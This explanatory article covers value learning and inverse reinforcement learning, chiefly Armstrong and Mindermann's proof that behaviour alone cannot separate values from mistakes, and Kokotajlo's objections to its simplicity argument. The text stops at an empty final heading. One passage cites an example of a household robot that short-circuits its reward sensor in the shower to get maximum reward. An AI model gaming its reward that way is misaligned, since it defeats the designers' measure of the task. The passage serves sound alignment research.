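# Value learning and the problem of telling human values from human mistakes

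## What is value learning, and what must it assume about people?

Value learning is a proposed way of aligning artificial intelligence, that is, getting AI systems to act as people would want. Its proponents doubt that anyone can write human values down as a list of rules, so they would build a system that infers what people want, usually from what they do or say, and then acts on the inference. Economists have done something similar since at least the 1970s, estimating preferences from people's choices. Both approaches depend on an assumption about how what people want affects what they do. People forget things, misjudge odds and act from habit, so a system that treats their behaviour as an exact record of their values will count some mistakes as values. According to the unidentifiability objection, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to tell values from mistakes without further assumptions.

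### Policy, reward function, planner and regret

Suppose a driver, Ana, can take either of two roads home from work. The ring road takes 25 minutes. The river road takes 35, but it has a view she enjoys. If each minute in the car subtracts one point and the view adds twelve, the ring road scores −25 and the river road −23. A rule like this, which gives a number to each action in each situation, is called a *reward function*, and it is used to represent a person's values formally. Ana's *policy* is what she would do in every situation, including which road she would take on a dry evening, in fog, or with the fuel light on.

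Something has to connect the two, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the *planner*. They define it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and error. If Ana wrongly believes that the river road takes 39 minutes, she calculates that it is worth −27, and her planner returns "ring road" even though her reward function favours the river road.

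*Regret* is the price of this. It is the value a person could have had by acting optimally for a given reward function, minus the value of what the person actually does:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R)

Here V is the expected total reward, and V\* is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve. Ana's regret is −23 − (−25), or two points a trip. This figure depends on the "given reward function." If the view were worth only eight points to her, the same policy would have no regret.

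### Why infer values instead of copying behaviour

An AI system could copy Ana's policy without learning her values, an approach called imitation learning. This works well enough for many purposes. But a copy of Ana's driving includes her error about the 39 minutes, and it offers no guidance when the city opens a new tunnel. A system that knew her reward function could look up the true travel times, work out the tunnel's value and choose better than she does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued for learning rewards because the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

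Economists have the same motive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, a statistical summary of past behaviour could not predict what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want, then used those estimates to compute how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The largest published application in machine learning that Rawat and Rust know of is closer to Ana's case. A team working with Google Maps data used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended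 routes by 16–24%.

Approaches to value learning differ in how much of a person's values the system needs to learn. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner learns the aims of a particular task, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function (for present purposes, a reward function) that captures what humans care about, so that an AI optimising it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. In *What is narrow value learning?*,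 he treats generality as a matter of degree, from an algorithm that infers what food someone likes to one that infers their life goals, and places nearly all existing research at the narrow end.

The two versions need very different things from the planner. A narrow learner needs only corrections that the person would readily recognise as such, and if it reproduces Ana's error about the river road, the loss is two points a trip. The ambitious learner is supposed to depart from what people do, perhaps radically, wherever their actions serve their values badly, so it needs an account of which actions those are. Christiano concedes that the ambitious version looks very hard, and he suspects that in many cases there is no unified "what I want" to find. He also thinks the narrow version could go further than it first appears, since a system might learn robust aims such as "remain in effective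 control of my AI systems" and pursue them as cleverly as it can. But he isn't sure that anything short of the ambitious version solves the problem in the end, because a sufficiently clever machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets the problem in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. The model includes a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.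 The observer knows all of these, sees the policy, and assumes it is optimal.

Which reward functions would make it optimal? Ng and Russell's answer is exact. If R lists the reward of every state, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of being in each state. The left-hand side is therefore, up to a factor of γ, the long-run value the person would lose in each state by taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The condition requires that this loss is never negative.

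These are linear inequalities, and a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. The region always contains R = 0, because every action is equally good for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell picked the reward function under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, with a penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. A standard linear-programming routine can find it. This rule is a sensible heuristic, but the person's behaviour provides no evidence for it. Ng and Russell also flagged the assumption that the person acts optimally as a problem for later work.

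### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is to assume that people choose better options more often, with random errors. This is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, and it makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions. Q(a) is the value of action a, counting its immediate reward and whatever follows if the person acts optimally afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

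Without her error about travel times, Ana values the river road at −23 and the ring road at −25. For a given β, her probability of choosing each road depends only on this two-point gap. At β = 0.5 she takes the river road with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. At β = 2 the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. At β = 0 she is equally likely to take either road, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

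An observer can infer the strength of a preference from the frequency of a choice only if they know β, because a gap of four points at β = 0.25 also gives 73%. A strong preference that Ana pursues carelessly looks the same as a weak one that she pursues with care. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, lists this among the standard limits of the method, since rescaling the reward has no visible effect if the noise is rescaled to match.

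The noise can also be interpreted in two ways. In the economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and by Rust in 1987, nobody makes a mistake. Each option has an extra component of reward that the chooser sees and the observer does not (perhaps Ana is expecting a phone call at home that evening). If these hidden components follow a particular bell-like distribution, they produce the same formula for a one-off choice such as hers. In much of the IRL literature, the formula is instead a model of imperfect optimising. So the 27% of evenings on which Ana takes the ring road could be lapses or good decisions, and the formula fits equally well either way.

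Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every IRL algorithm must assume some relationship between policy and reward. Most current ones assume one of three: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, or a variant of noisy rationality in which the person gets a bonus for keeping their choices random. None of the three allows for an error that always leans the same way. If we restore Ana's mistaken estimate of 39 minutes and set β = 2, she takes the ring road on 98% of evenings. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and knows the true travel times will conclude that the view is worth eight points to her, when it is actually worth twelve.

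### What stays ambiguous even with a perfectly rational person

Even if we again ignore Ana's error and the noise, behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, for reasons that researchers understood well before they worried about irrationality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort these reasons into two groups.

Some of the ambiguity concerns only how the reward function is written, and researchers don't worry much about it. If you add a constant to every state's reward, or multiply all the rewards by a positive number, an optimal agent behaves identically in every possible environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives in different units, like a price in dollars or in cents. Amin and Singh also put the all-constant reward in this group, because it is compatible with any behaviour.

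The rest arises because one environment tests only some of a person's preferences. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent on a grid that always walks by a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the way, y, gives a smaller reward. No amount of watching the agent in that grid will show which is true, but watching it after the walls are moved can. In a second layout, the agent's behavior shows that it values y. In a third, it goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows roughly how much it values y.

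Amin and Singh then prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can remove this ambiguity altogether. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has such control, and the proof also relies on the agent choosing optimally in every environment.

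Assuming noisy rationality with a known β leaves a similar gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts a 2002 proof by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that, under this assumption, choices in a single environment determine the reward function only up to a "potential". This means that adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving would produce the same choices. For example, an observer could give Ana twelve points for the left turn that leads to the river and nothing for the river itself. Ignoring discounting, her total reward and her driving would be unchanged. But if roadworks divert the left turn through an industrial estate, Ana will stop turning left, while a system that learned the reward for the turn will keep turning left because it still gets twelve points at the junction.

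That is awkward because transfer to new situations was a main reason for wanting a reward function. Skalse and Abate show that for all three standard models the ambiguity does no harm while the system stays in the environment where it learned, but that safe transfer to a different environment can't be guaranteed. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is defined as the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function fits noisy-rational behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the behaviour in other notation. More environments help here too. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

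So when an agent's rationality is known, an observer has a fairly good chance of learning its reward function by watching it in varied tasks. It is much less clear that variety helps when the planner is also unknown, because the observer must then find a whole *decomposition*, a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as a further kind of unidentifiability, which watching the agent in many tasks will not necessarily resolve. Ana, the driver in the earlier example, believes the river road takes four minutes longer than it does. A second driver knows the travel times and enjoys the view as much as Ana, but dislikes the river road's bends by four points. Fog, roadworks or a new tunnel will never make the two choose differently, because Ana's misjudgement and the second driver's dislike always lower their ratings of the river road by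 the same amount. A helpful system should send Ana along the river and keep the second driver on the ring road, but it can't tell from their route choices which of them is in the car.

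## What does the impossibility result prove?

The differences between Ana and the driver who dislikes bends happen to cancel out, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the difficulty is general. Their paper circulated from 2017 and appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It shows that whatever a person does, every reward function is compatible with their behavior under some planner, and that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the right one. One step in the argument about simplicity is a conjecture, which is easy to miss.

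### An agent with three buttons

Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, using an imaginary agent called H. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outsider can press a third, X. H's entire program is to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch between B(0) and B(1) whenever the outsider presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

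Armstrong gives three accounts of what H wants. In the first, H wants to press B(0), and X works like "coercive brain surgery". In the second, H wants to press B(1), and X releases it from something like tiresome social obligations. In the third, X changes which button gives H pleasure, and H always does what it wants. Somebody who wished H well would keep X from being pressed if it is surgery and press it at once if it is a release. The well-wisher already knows H's entire program, but all three accounts predict the same button presses, so neither the program nor the presses show which account is right.

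Some of the post's readers replied that H is too simple to want anything. One compared it to a pen with a retractable tip, which also behaves differently after someone presses a button. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially those people haven't examined, behave much like H, swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant. Another reader proposed chess programs as a better test, since some might prefer to keep both bishops even if it loses them the game. Armstrong thought this illustrated his point. Such a program may want to keep its bishops, or it may want only to win and overvalue bishops because somebody programmed it badly. This is a better example than H because a chess program is clearly trying to do something.

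### Every reward function fits every policy

H is only an illustration. In their proof, Armstrong and Mindermann allow any rewards between −1 and 1. They assume, as in the basic form of inverse reinforcement learning, that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what Ana would do on roads that nobody has built yet. Watching her for longer would therefore add nothing. The observer does not know how her brain produces these actions, a subject the paper covers only in an appendix about a poker player.

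The policy must assign one fixed action to each state. This is less restrictive than it seems, because a "state" can include the person's entire history. The policy can therefore represent learning, moods and apparently random choices.

A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
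- For every planner p that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for any R. The second half holds by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function. Observation can therefore rule out some planners, such as one that always brings Ana home along the river, but it can't rule out any reward function.

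The result doesn't depend on the strange case of a planner that ignores its input. Suppose Ana is choosing between two roads, and she may prefer the ring road, prefer the river road or not care. A planner assigns a road to each of these three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible planners. Ana takes the ring road. If she prefers the river road, four of the eight planners explain her choice, namely those that assign the ring road to that preference, whatever they assign to the other two reward functions. Four planners also explain it if she prefers the ring road, and four if she doesn't care. An observer who began by treating all eight planners as equally likely therefore learns nothing about what she wants. The same count works for any finite number of policies and reward functions.

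In the language of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this quantity is undefined until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. They regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem, the difficulty of deriving what ought to be from what is. In both cases the argument needs a further premise. They call such a premise a *normative assumption*, a belief about values or mistakes that can't come from observation.

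With such a premise, inference can work. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, re-examines an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues. Simulated agents walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops, and a program inferred both their tastes and their planners with decent success. But the program considered only six planners. Some gave in to a nearby doughnut shop against their own long-term plans, and some didn't know which restaurants were open, but none worked against its own goals. Even with this restriction, one conclusion was that the agent either made very noisy choices or failed to foresee its own temptations. A reward function that barely distinguishes between restaurants looks much like heavy noise, so the data narrowed down the combination of planner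 and reward without determining either.

Later authors often cite the theorem in a short form. For example, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that preferences can't be inferred "from our behavior alone". This is accurate, but the reader has to notice the word "alone".

### Half of the maximum regret

An observer who can't tell which reward function is correct might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann take a limit on how well this can work from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about learning systems whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot might suspect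 that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead. But if any kind of corruption is possible, the cake reward might be false and the shower reward real, and the robot has no way to tell which.

Armstrong and Mindermann put a person's planner in the place of the faulty sensor. The robot sees a distorted version of the true reward, and the observer of a human being sees a distorted version of the best policy. If any distortion is possible, then for every policy π that the system might follow,

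max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, while the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. This means that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy.

For example, suppose a system must choose A or B for someone, with no information except that one is worth 1 and the other −1. If it chooses A and A is the good one, the regret is 0. If B is the good one, the person gets −1 when they could have had 1, so the regret is 2, the largest possible. If the system instead tosses a fair coin, the expected reward is 0, so the regret is 1 whichever option is good. No other odds give a lower worst-case regret. If the system picks A with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q when A is good and 2q when B is good, and the larger of these is always at least 1.

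The general proof uses the same idea. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, G, between its best and worst policies. G is the largest regret possible. Under −R every policy's value changes sign, so the best policy for R is the worst for −R, and vice versa. If a policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by G − x under −R, so its regret is at least G/2 under one of the two. By Theorem 1, R and −R are both compatible with whatever the person did, so the system can't determine from the observations which of the two is correct.

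Copying the person does not avoid the problem. Every reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour, including one that gives −1 to whatever she does in each situation and 1 to anything else. A system that drives exactly as she does would have the largest possible regret under that function. The coin-tosser is safer by this measure, but only because it is useless, with an expected reward of zero.

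Nobody believes that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does. The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They treat it as a reason to specify that connection. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that applying the theorem to human preferences had taken little work, and advised them to put more weight on the argument about simplicity, which was new.

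### How this differs from the ordinary ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning was already ambiguous when everyone assumed that people act optimally. One thing the theorem adds is that the ambiguity is greater when the observer doesn't know the planner. When the observer does know it, behaviour narrows the reward function to a family whose members have a good deal in common. If Ana is noisily rational and takes the river road on 98% of evenings, it has to be worth more to her than the ring road. A reward function and its negative can both fit her behaviour only if all her options are equally good to her, whereas they always both fit when the planner is unknown.

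More data also doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner can return the observed policy for each of a hundred environments as easily as for one. With a known planner, varied environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two different discount factors can do the same, which is like watching a more patient and a less patient version of one person, but they assume a known form of noisy rationality.

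In Amin and Singh's experiment, the experimenter has complete control over the environment but can still infer the wrong values. Suppose the agent always picks whatever it values least. When it chooses between pairs of states, the experimenter will label its worst state "best" and its best state "worst". The agent's later choices between gambles will be perfectly consistent with those labels, so the experimenter will infer the exact reverse of its reward function (up to the choice of units) without seeing anything odd in the data.

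A system that acts on the reversed reward function goes wrong immediately, even in the environment where it learned, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the ordinary ambiguity harmless there. The problem also doesn't require planners as bizarre as this one. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for people whose only error is a fixed distortion in how they perceive outcomes.

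### Degenerate decompositions

Most of the planners that Theorem 1 allows are arbitrary, and a sensible observer would want a reason to take any of them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore construct three *degenerate* decompositions, which are clearly wrong about people but very easy to describe.

The *indifferent* decomposition combines the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns π for every reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Ana acts as she does without wanting anything.

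The *greedy* decomposition uses a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action that the person's policy π picks and 0 to every other action, so the planner reproduces π. On this account, Ana always does exactly what she wants, even when she drives off with her shopping on the roof of the car.

For the *anti-greedy* decomposition, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner:

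−p(R) = p(−R)

Given a reward function R, the planner −p does what p would do given −R. The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Pairing it with −R_π produces π again, because the two minus signs cancel. On this account, Ana always makes the worst available choice.

The same double negation works on any decomposition. In the sensible account, Ana misjudges the river road's travel time. Negating both the planner and the reward function in that account gives a woman who enjoys every extra minute in the car, dislikes the view and chooses what she likes least, but who drives exactly as Ana does. The table compares all five accounts of Ana's decision to take the ring road.

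| Decomposition | What Ana wants | Her choice of the ring road | What a system serving this reward function would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A short drive and a view | A mistake costing two points | The river road |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Neither right nor wrong | Either road |
| Greedy | To do whatever she does | Correct | The ring road |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything else | The worst choice | The river road |
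| Sensible, negated | A long drive and no view | Correct, by two points | The ring road |

The last row looks odd because two errors cancel out. This version of Ana aims for the road she likes less, misjudges which one that is, and ends up on the road she likes more. The anti-greedy row recommends the right road only by luck. The same reward function penalises stopping at red lights, because Ana stops at them. If the city opened a tunnel that got her home in ten minutes, a system that had adopted the negated values would rank it below both roads.

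### Why simplicity doesn't single out the sensible decomposition

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning, where researchers call them "no free lunch" theorems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, so the points alone never determine the curve. In practice, researchers get around this by preferring simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. One could try the same thing here, since "Ana likes the view but has the travel time wrong" sounds simpler than a reward function that lists every action she would ever take. Armstrong writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he initially thought simplicity might help.

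Testing the idea requires an exact measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because usually no description of them is much shorter than the full list. An observer who favours simplicity gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program.

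The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and all the others take pages to write. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only *c-reasonable* languages, in which it takes at most c extra bits to turn any compatible decomposition into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy one, or to negate it. They argue that ordinary languages qualify because the steps involved are small: applying a planner to a reward function, checking whether an action matches a policy, finding the largest number in a list, and adding a minus sign.

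Given this definition, the proof starts with the shortest program for the simplest compatible decomposition. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function makes the program output π, because the decomposition is compatible. Adding another instruction, to return π for every reward function and set the reward to zero, turns it into a program for the indifferent decomposition. This program is at most c bits longer than the original.

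We could instead have added the greedy planner and an instruction to give a reward of 1 to the actions in π and 0 to all others. Adding two minus signs to that would produce the anti-greedy version. So all three degenerate decompositions are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible one, which is the paper's Proposition 7.

Proposition 8 shows that the complexities of the sensible decomposition and its negative differ by at most c bits. Adding two minus signs to a program for either one produces a program for the other and lengthens it by at most c bits. So for any account of what somebody values, there is an account of almost the same length on which they value the exact opposite, and it predicts their behaviour just as well.

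How much this establishes depends on c. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one hypothesis about a thousand times as likely as another. The reviewer who doubted the regret bound raised a similar worry about Armstrong and Mindermann's draft, noting that its constant could be large and asking for an upper limit. The published paper gives no limit and requires only a value that "we feel is intuitively low enough". The objection is fair, but a larger c wouldn't help the observer. If a language favours Ana's real values over their negative by ten bits, that advantage comes from the choice of language. No observation of Ana could confirm or correct it, since both decompositions predict everything she does.

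### What remains a conjecture

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't establish how complex the sensible one is. The sensible decomposition could be the simplest of all, a few bits simpler than the degenerate ones. Simplicity would then slightly favour the right answer, by an amount that depends on the programming language and that more data would not increase.

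Armstrong and Mindermann believe the situation is worse than this. Their Conjecture 9 is that any reasonable decomposition of a human policy is much more complex than the simplest one. If it is true, an observer who favours simplicity will prefer the degenerate decompositions by a factor that doubles with each bit of extra complexity. A gap of a hundred bits would outweigh any modest advantage that the choice of language could give the sensible decomposition. Their main reason for the conjecture is that a sensible decomposition has to include how far each of a person's actions falls short of what the person values, which the degenerate ones can leave out. They also argue that including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity would not help.

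Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", which they take to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They suspect that anyone who found one would already have solved most of the problem. In the draft sent to the NeurIPS reviewers, one of the theorems rested on the explicit assumption that the reasonable decomposition is complex. A reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft hadn't justified, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

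Not all of this is proved, though the paper can easily give that impression. Near the start of the technical part, an "informal simplicity theorem" includes the claim that degenerate decompositions are simpler than the reasonable one. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group where Armstrong worked, went further in its own summary, announcing that the paper had shown that an AI that favours simpler hypotheses will come to favour simpler but incorrect models of a person. This conclusion follows only if the conjecture is true.

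## Does the argument about simplicity hold?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for Conjecture 9, that a sensible decomposition is far from the simplest one. They describe these arguments as mostly qualitative.

### Why a sensible decomposition might be complex

One argument is that human error is full of detail. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To separate values from mistakes, a full decomposition has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists. More generally, it determines a person's regret in every situation, which amounts to a huge table of numbers with no obvious pattern. The table is trivial for the degenerate decompositions, since regret is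 always zero for the indifferent and greedy ones and one point at every step for the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann think this difference is easy to underestimate because judging other people feels simple, as social skills do, although both are very hard to program. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, that what comes easily to people is often hardest for machines.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. The order of questions in a survey can also affect how people assess their own values. So anyone who writes down one decomposition of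 Ana's behaviour must settle many points that her behaviour leaves open, and the result will reflect their culture, their personality and even how they were asked. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the decomposition contains a lot of information beyond Ana's policy, and is therefore more complex than the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for getting from behaviour to values. The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1940s, is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people choose rationally.

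### Could the sensible account also be the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that these arguments do little to support the conjecture. The conjecture depends on how long the sensible decomposition is compared with the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour. That program must be long too, since the behaviour comes from a huge, messy neural network in an extremely varied world. Perhaps the shortest way to generate it is to write down what the person wants and how they plan, then apply the second to the first. Kokotajlo calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He doesn't believe it, but he argues that nothing in the paper rules it out.

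Proposition 7 is consistent with this hypothesis. The indifferent decomposition's planner can use any available shortcut, including the sensible decomposition itself, so it need not be an enormous list of everything Ana would ever do. If the sensible decomposition is the shortest program that produces her behaviour, the indifferent version is the same program with a few instructions added.

Kokotajlo also rejects the step from "contains more information" to "is more complex". A short program can print a list of the first ten thousand prime numbers by testing each number for divisors. The program contains a rule for deciding whether any further number is prime, which the list doesn't state, but this doesn't make the program more complex than the list. If no shorter program prints the list, the rule adds no complexity. In the same way, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might also reveal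 which of her choices are mistakes.

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong agreed that this half of the argument has much weaker formal support than the other. In his restatement, the sensible decomposition generates both the person's policy and the table of their mistakes, so it must be about as long as the shortest program that generates both. If some short calculation gets from the policy to the table, the table adds almost nothing to the length. Otherwise, it adds roughly the amount of information that the policy leaves out. Armstrong took the failure to find a short calculation as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo replied that assuming the table adds to the length means assuming that his hypothesis is false.

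Kokotajlo is right about the argument from detail, because a short program can still generate a very detailed table. The historical argument is weak too. Nobody has come close to finding the shortest program for human behaviour, so nobody knows whether it contains anything that looks like values.

The argument from disagreement holds up better, because we can check it by counting. Suppose reasonable people could disagree on forty yes-or-no questions about which of Ana's habits are mistakes. That gives 2⁴⁰ decompositions that someone might find reasonable. There are fewer than 2³⁰ programs shorter than thirty bits, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in a thousand of these decompositions from her policy. One of those few could still be correct, but that would take some luck.

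A commenter on the exchange made this point more roughly, arguing that if N decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is also the simplest is roughly 1 in N. Kokotajlo objected that every good theory has many variants with a pointless twist added, and that a search for the simplest theory never selects those. The objection is fair when the rivals are variants of this kind, but an American and an Indian explanation of the same act need not be related in that way. For the hypothesis to hold, the shortest program would have to agree with the right set of judgements, if there is one, on nearly every disputed point.

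### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with initial conditions C and laws L, which together generate all events E, so that L(C) = E. This pair also has degenerate rivals. In one, the universe begins as a void and the laws specify that E happens. In another, the initial conditions are E and the laws do nothing.

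The choice between these pairs matters for questions about what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether missiles would have been launched if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the laws simply state that E happens, changing the conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. Kokotajlo pointed out that the three arguments for complexity also apply here. Physics is complicated, the true laws contain information that the history of events doesn't, and physicists haven't finished looking for them. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics.

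Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict the world, which is like working out a person's policy, and that dividing the policy into values and mistakes is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but we would still have to decide how to divide the policy. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating laws from conditions.

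Other commenters found better reasons to think the two cases differ. One noted that the history of the universe shows the laws being applied repeatedly. The state of the world at each moment is an input and the next state is the output, so E contains a vast number of worked examples. A planner takes a reward function and outputs a whole policy, so even complete knowledge of Ana's policy gives only one example of her planner's output, without the input.

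Another commenter expected physics to follow a simple set of laws that stays the same whatever the starting conditions, but would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. If people have no such reward, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for their behaviour to contain one. Kokotajlo suspects something similar. He expects a better science of the brain to describe many components, and people to argue about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. So the comparison with physics exposes a weakness in the three arguments, but it gives little reason to think that simplicity can find values.

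### Counting running time

An observer could also penalise programs that take a long time to run. Kokotajlo thinks this is more appropriate for a finite mind, partly because length alone can favour absurd explanations. A very short program might simulate a universe until some civilisation in it happened to write out Ana's policy, then copy the text. A penalty on running time would count heavily against such a program.

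It might also seem to count against the greedy decomposition, whose reward function gives 1 to whatever Ana would do. To find the best action, the greedy planner checks every available action, and each check involves working out what Ana would do. With a hundred actions, this takes about a hundred times as long as running her policy once. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

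Kt = length of planner + length of reward function + log(running time)

KT = length of planner + length of reward function + running time

A hundredfold slowdown adds less than seven bits under Kt, with logarithms to base two, but could outweigh everything else under KT. Neither measure penalises the indifferent decomposition, whose planner ignores the reward function and runs Ana's policy once. The greedy decomposition can also avoid the penalty if its planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code rewards only what Ana would do, skip the checks and run her policy directly. The same method works for the anti-greedy decomposition. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

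They also reject some related repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent decomposition, whose reward is always zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions but allows hybrids. For example, Ana might want nothing before noon and, after noon, want to do exactly what she does. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would be enough to rule out the original three, but that others almost as degenerate would replace them. He said that an observer who had excluded all of those would have specified the sensible decomposition by hand.

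Kokotajlo gives the same answer about running time. The appendix shows that degenerate decompositions score nearly as well as anything can, but the sensible one might still score best. He is right that the appendix doesn't rule this out, though he doesn't claim to know whether a measure that includes running time would work.

### What survives the objections

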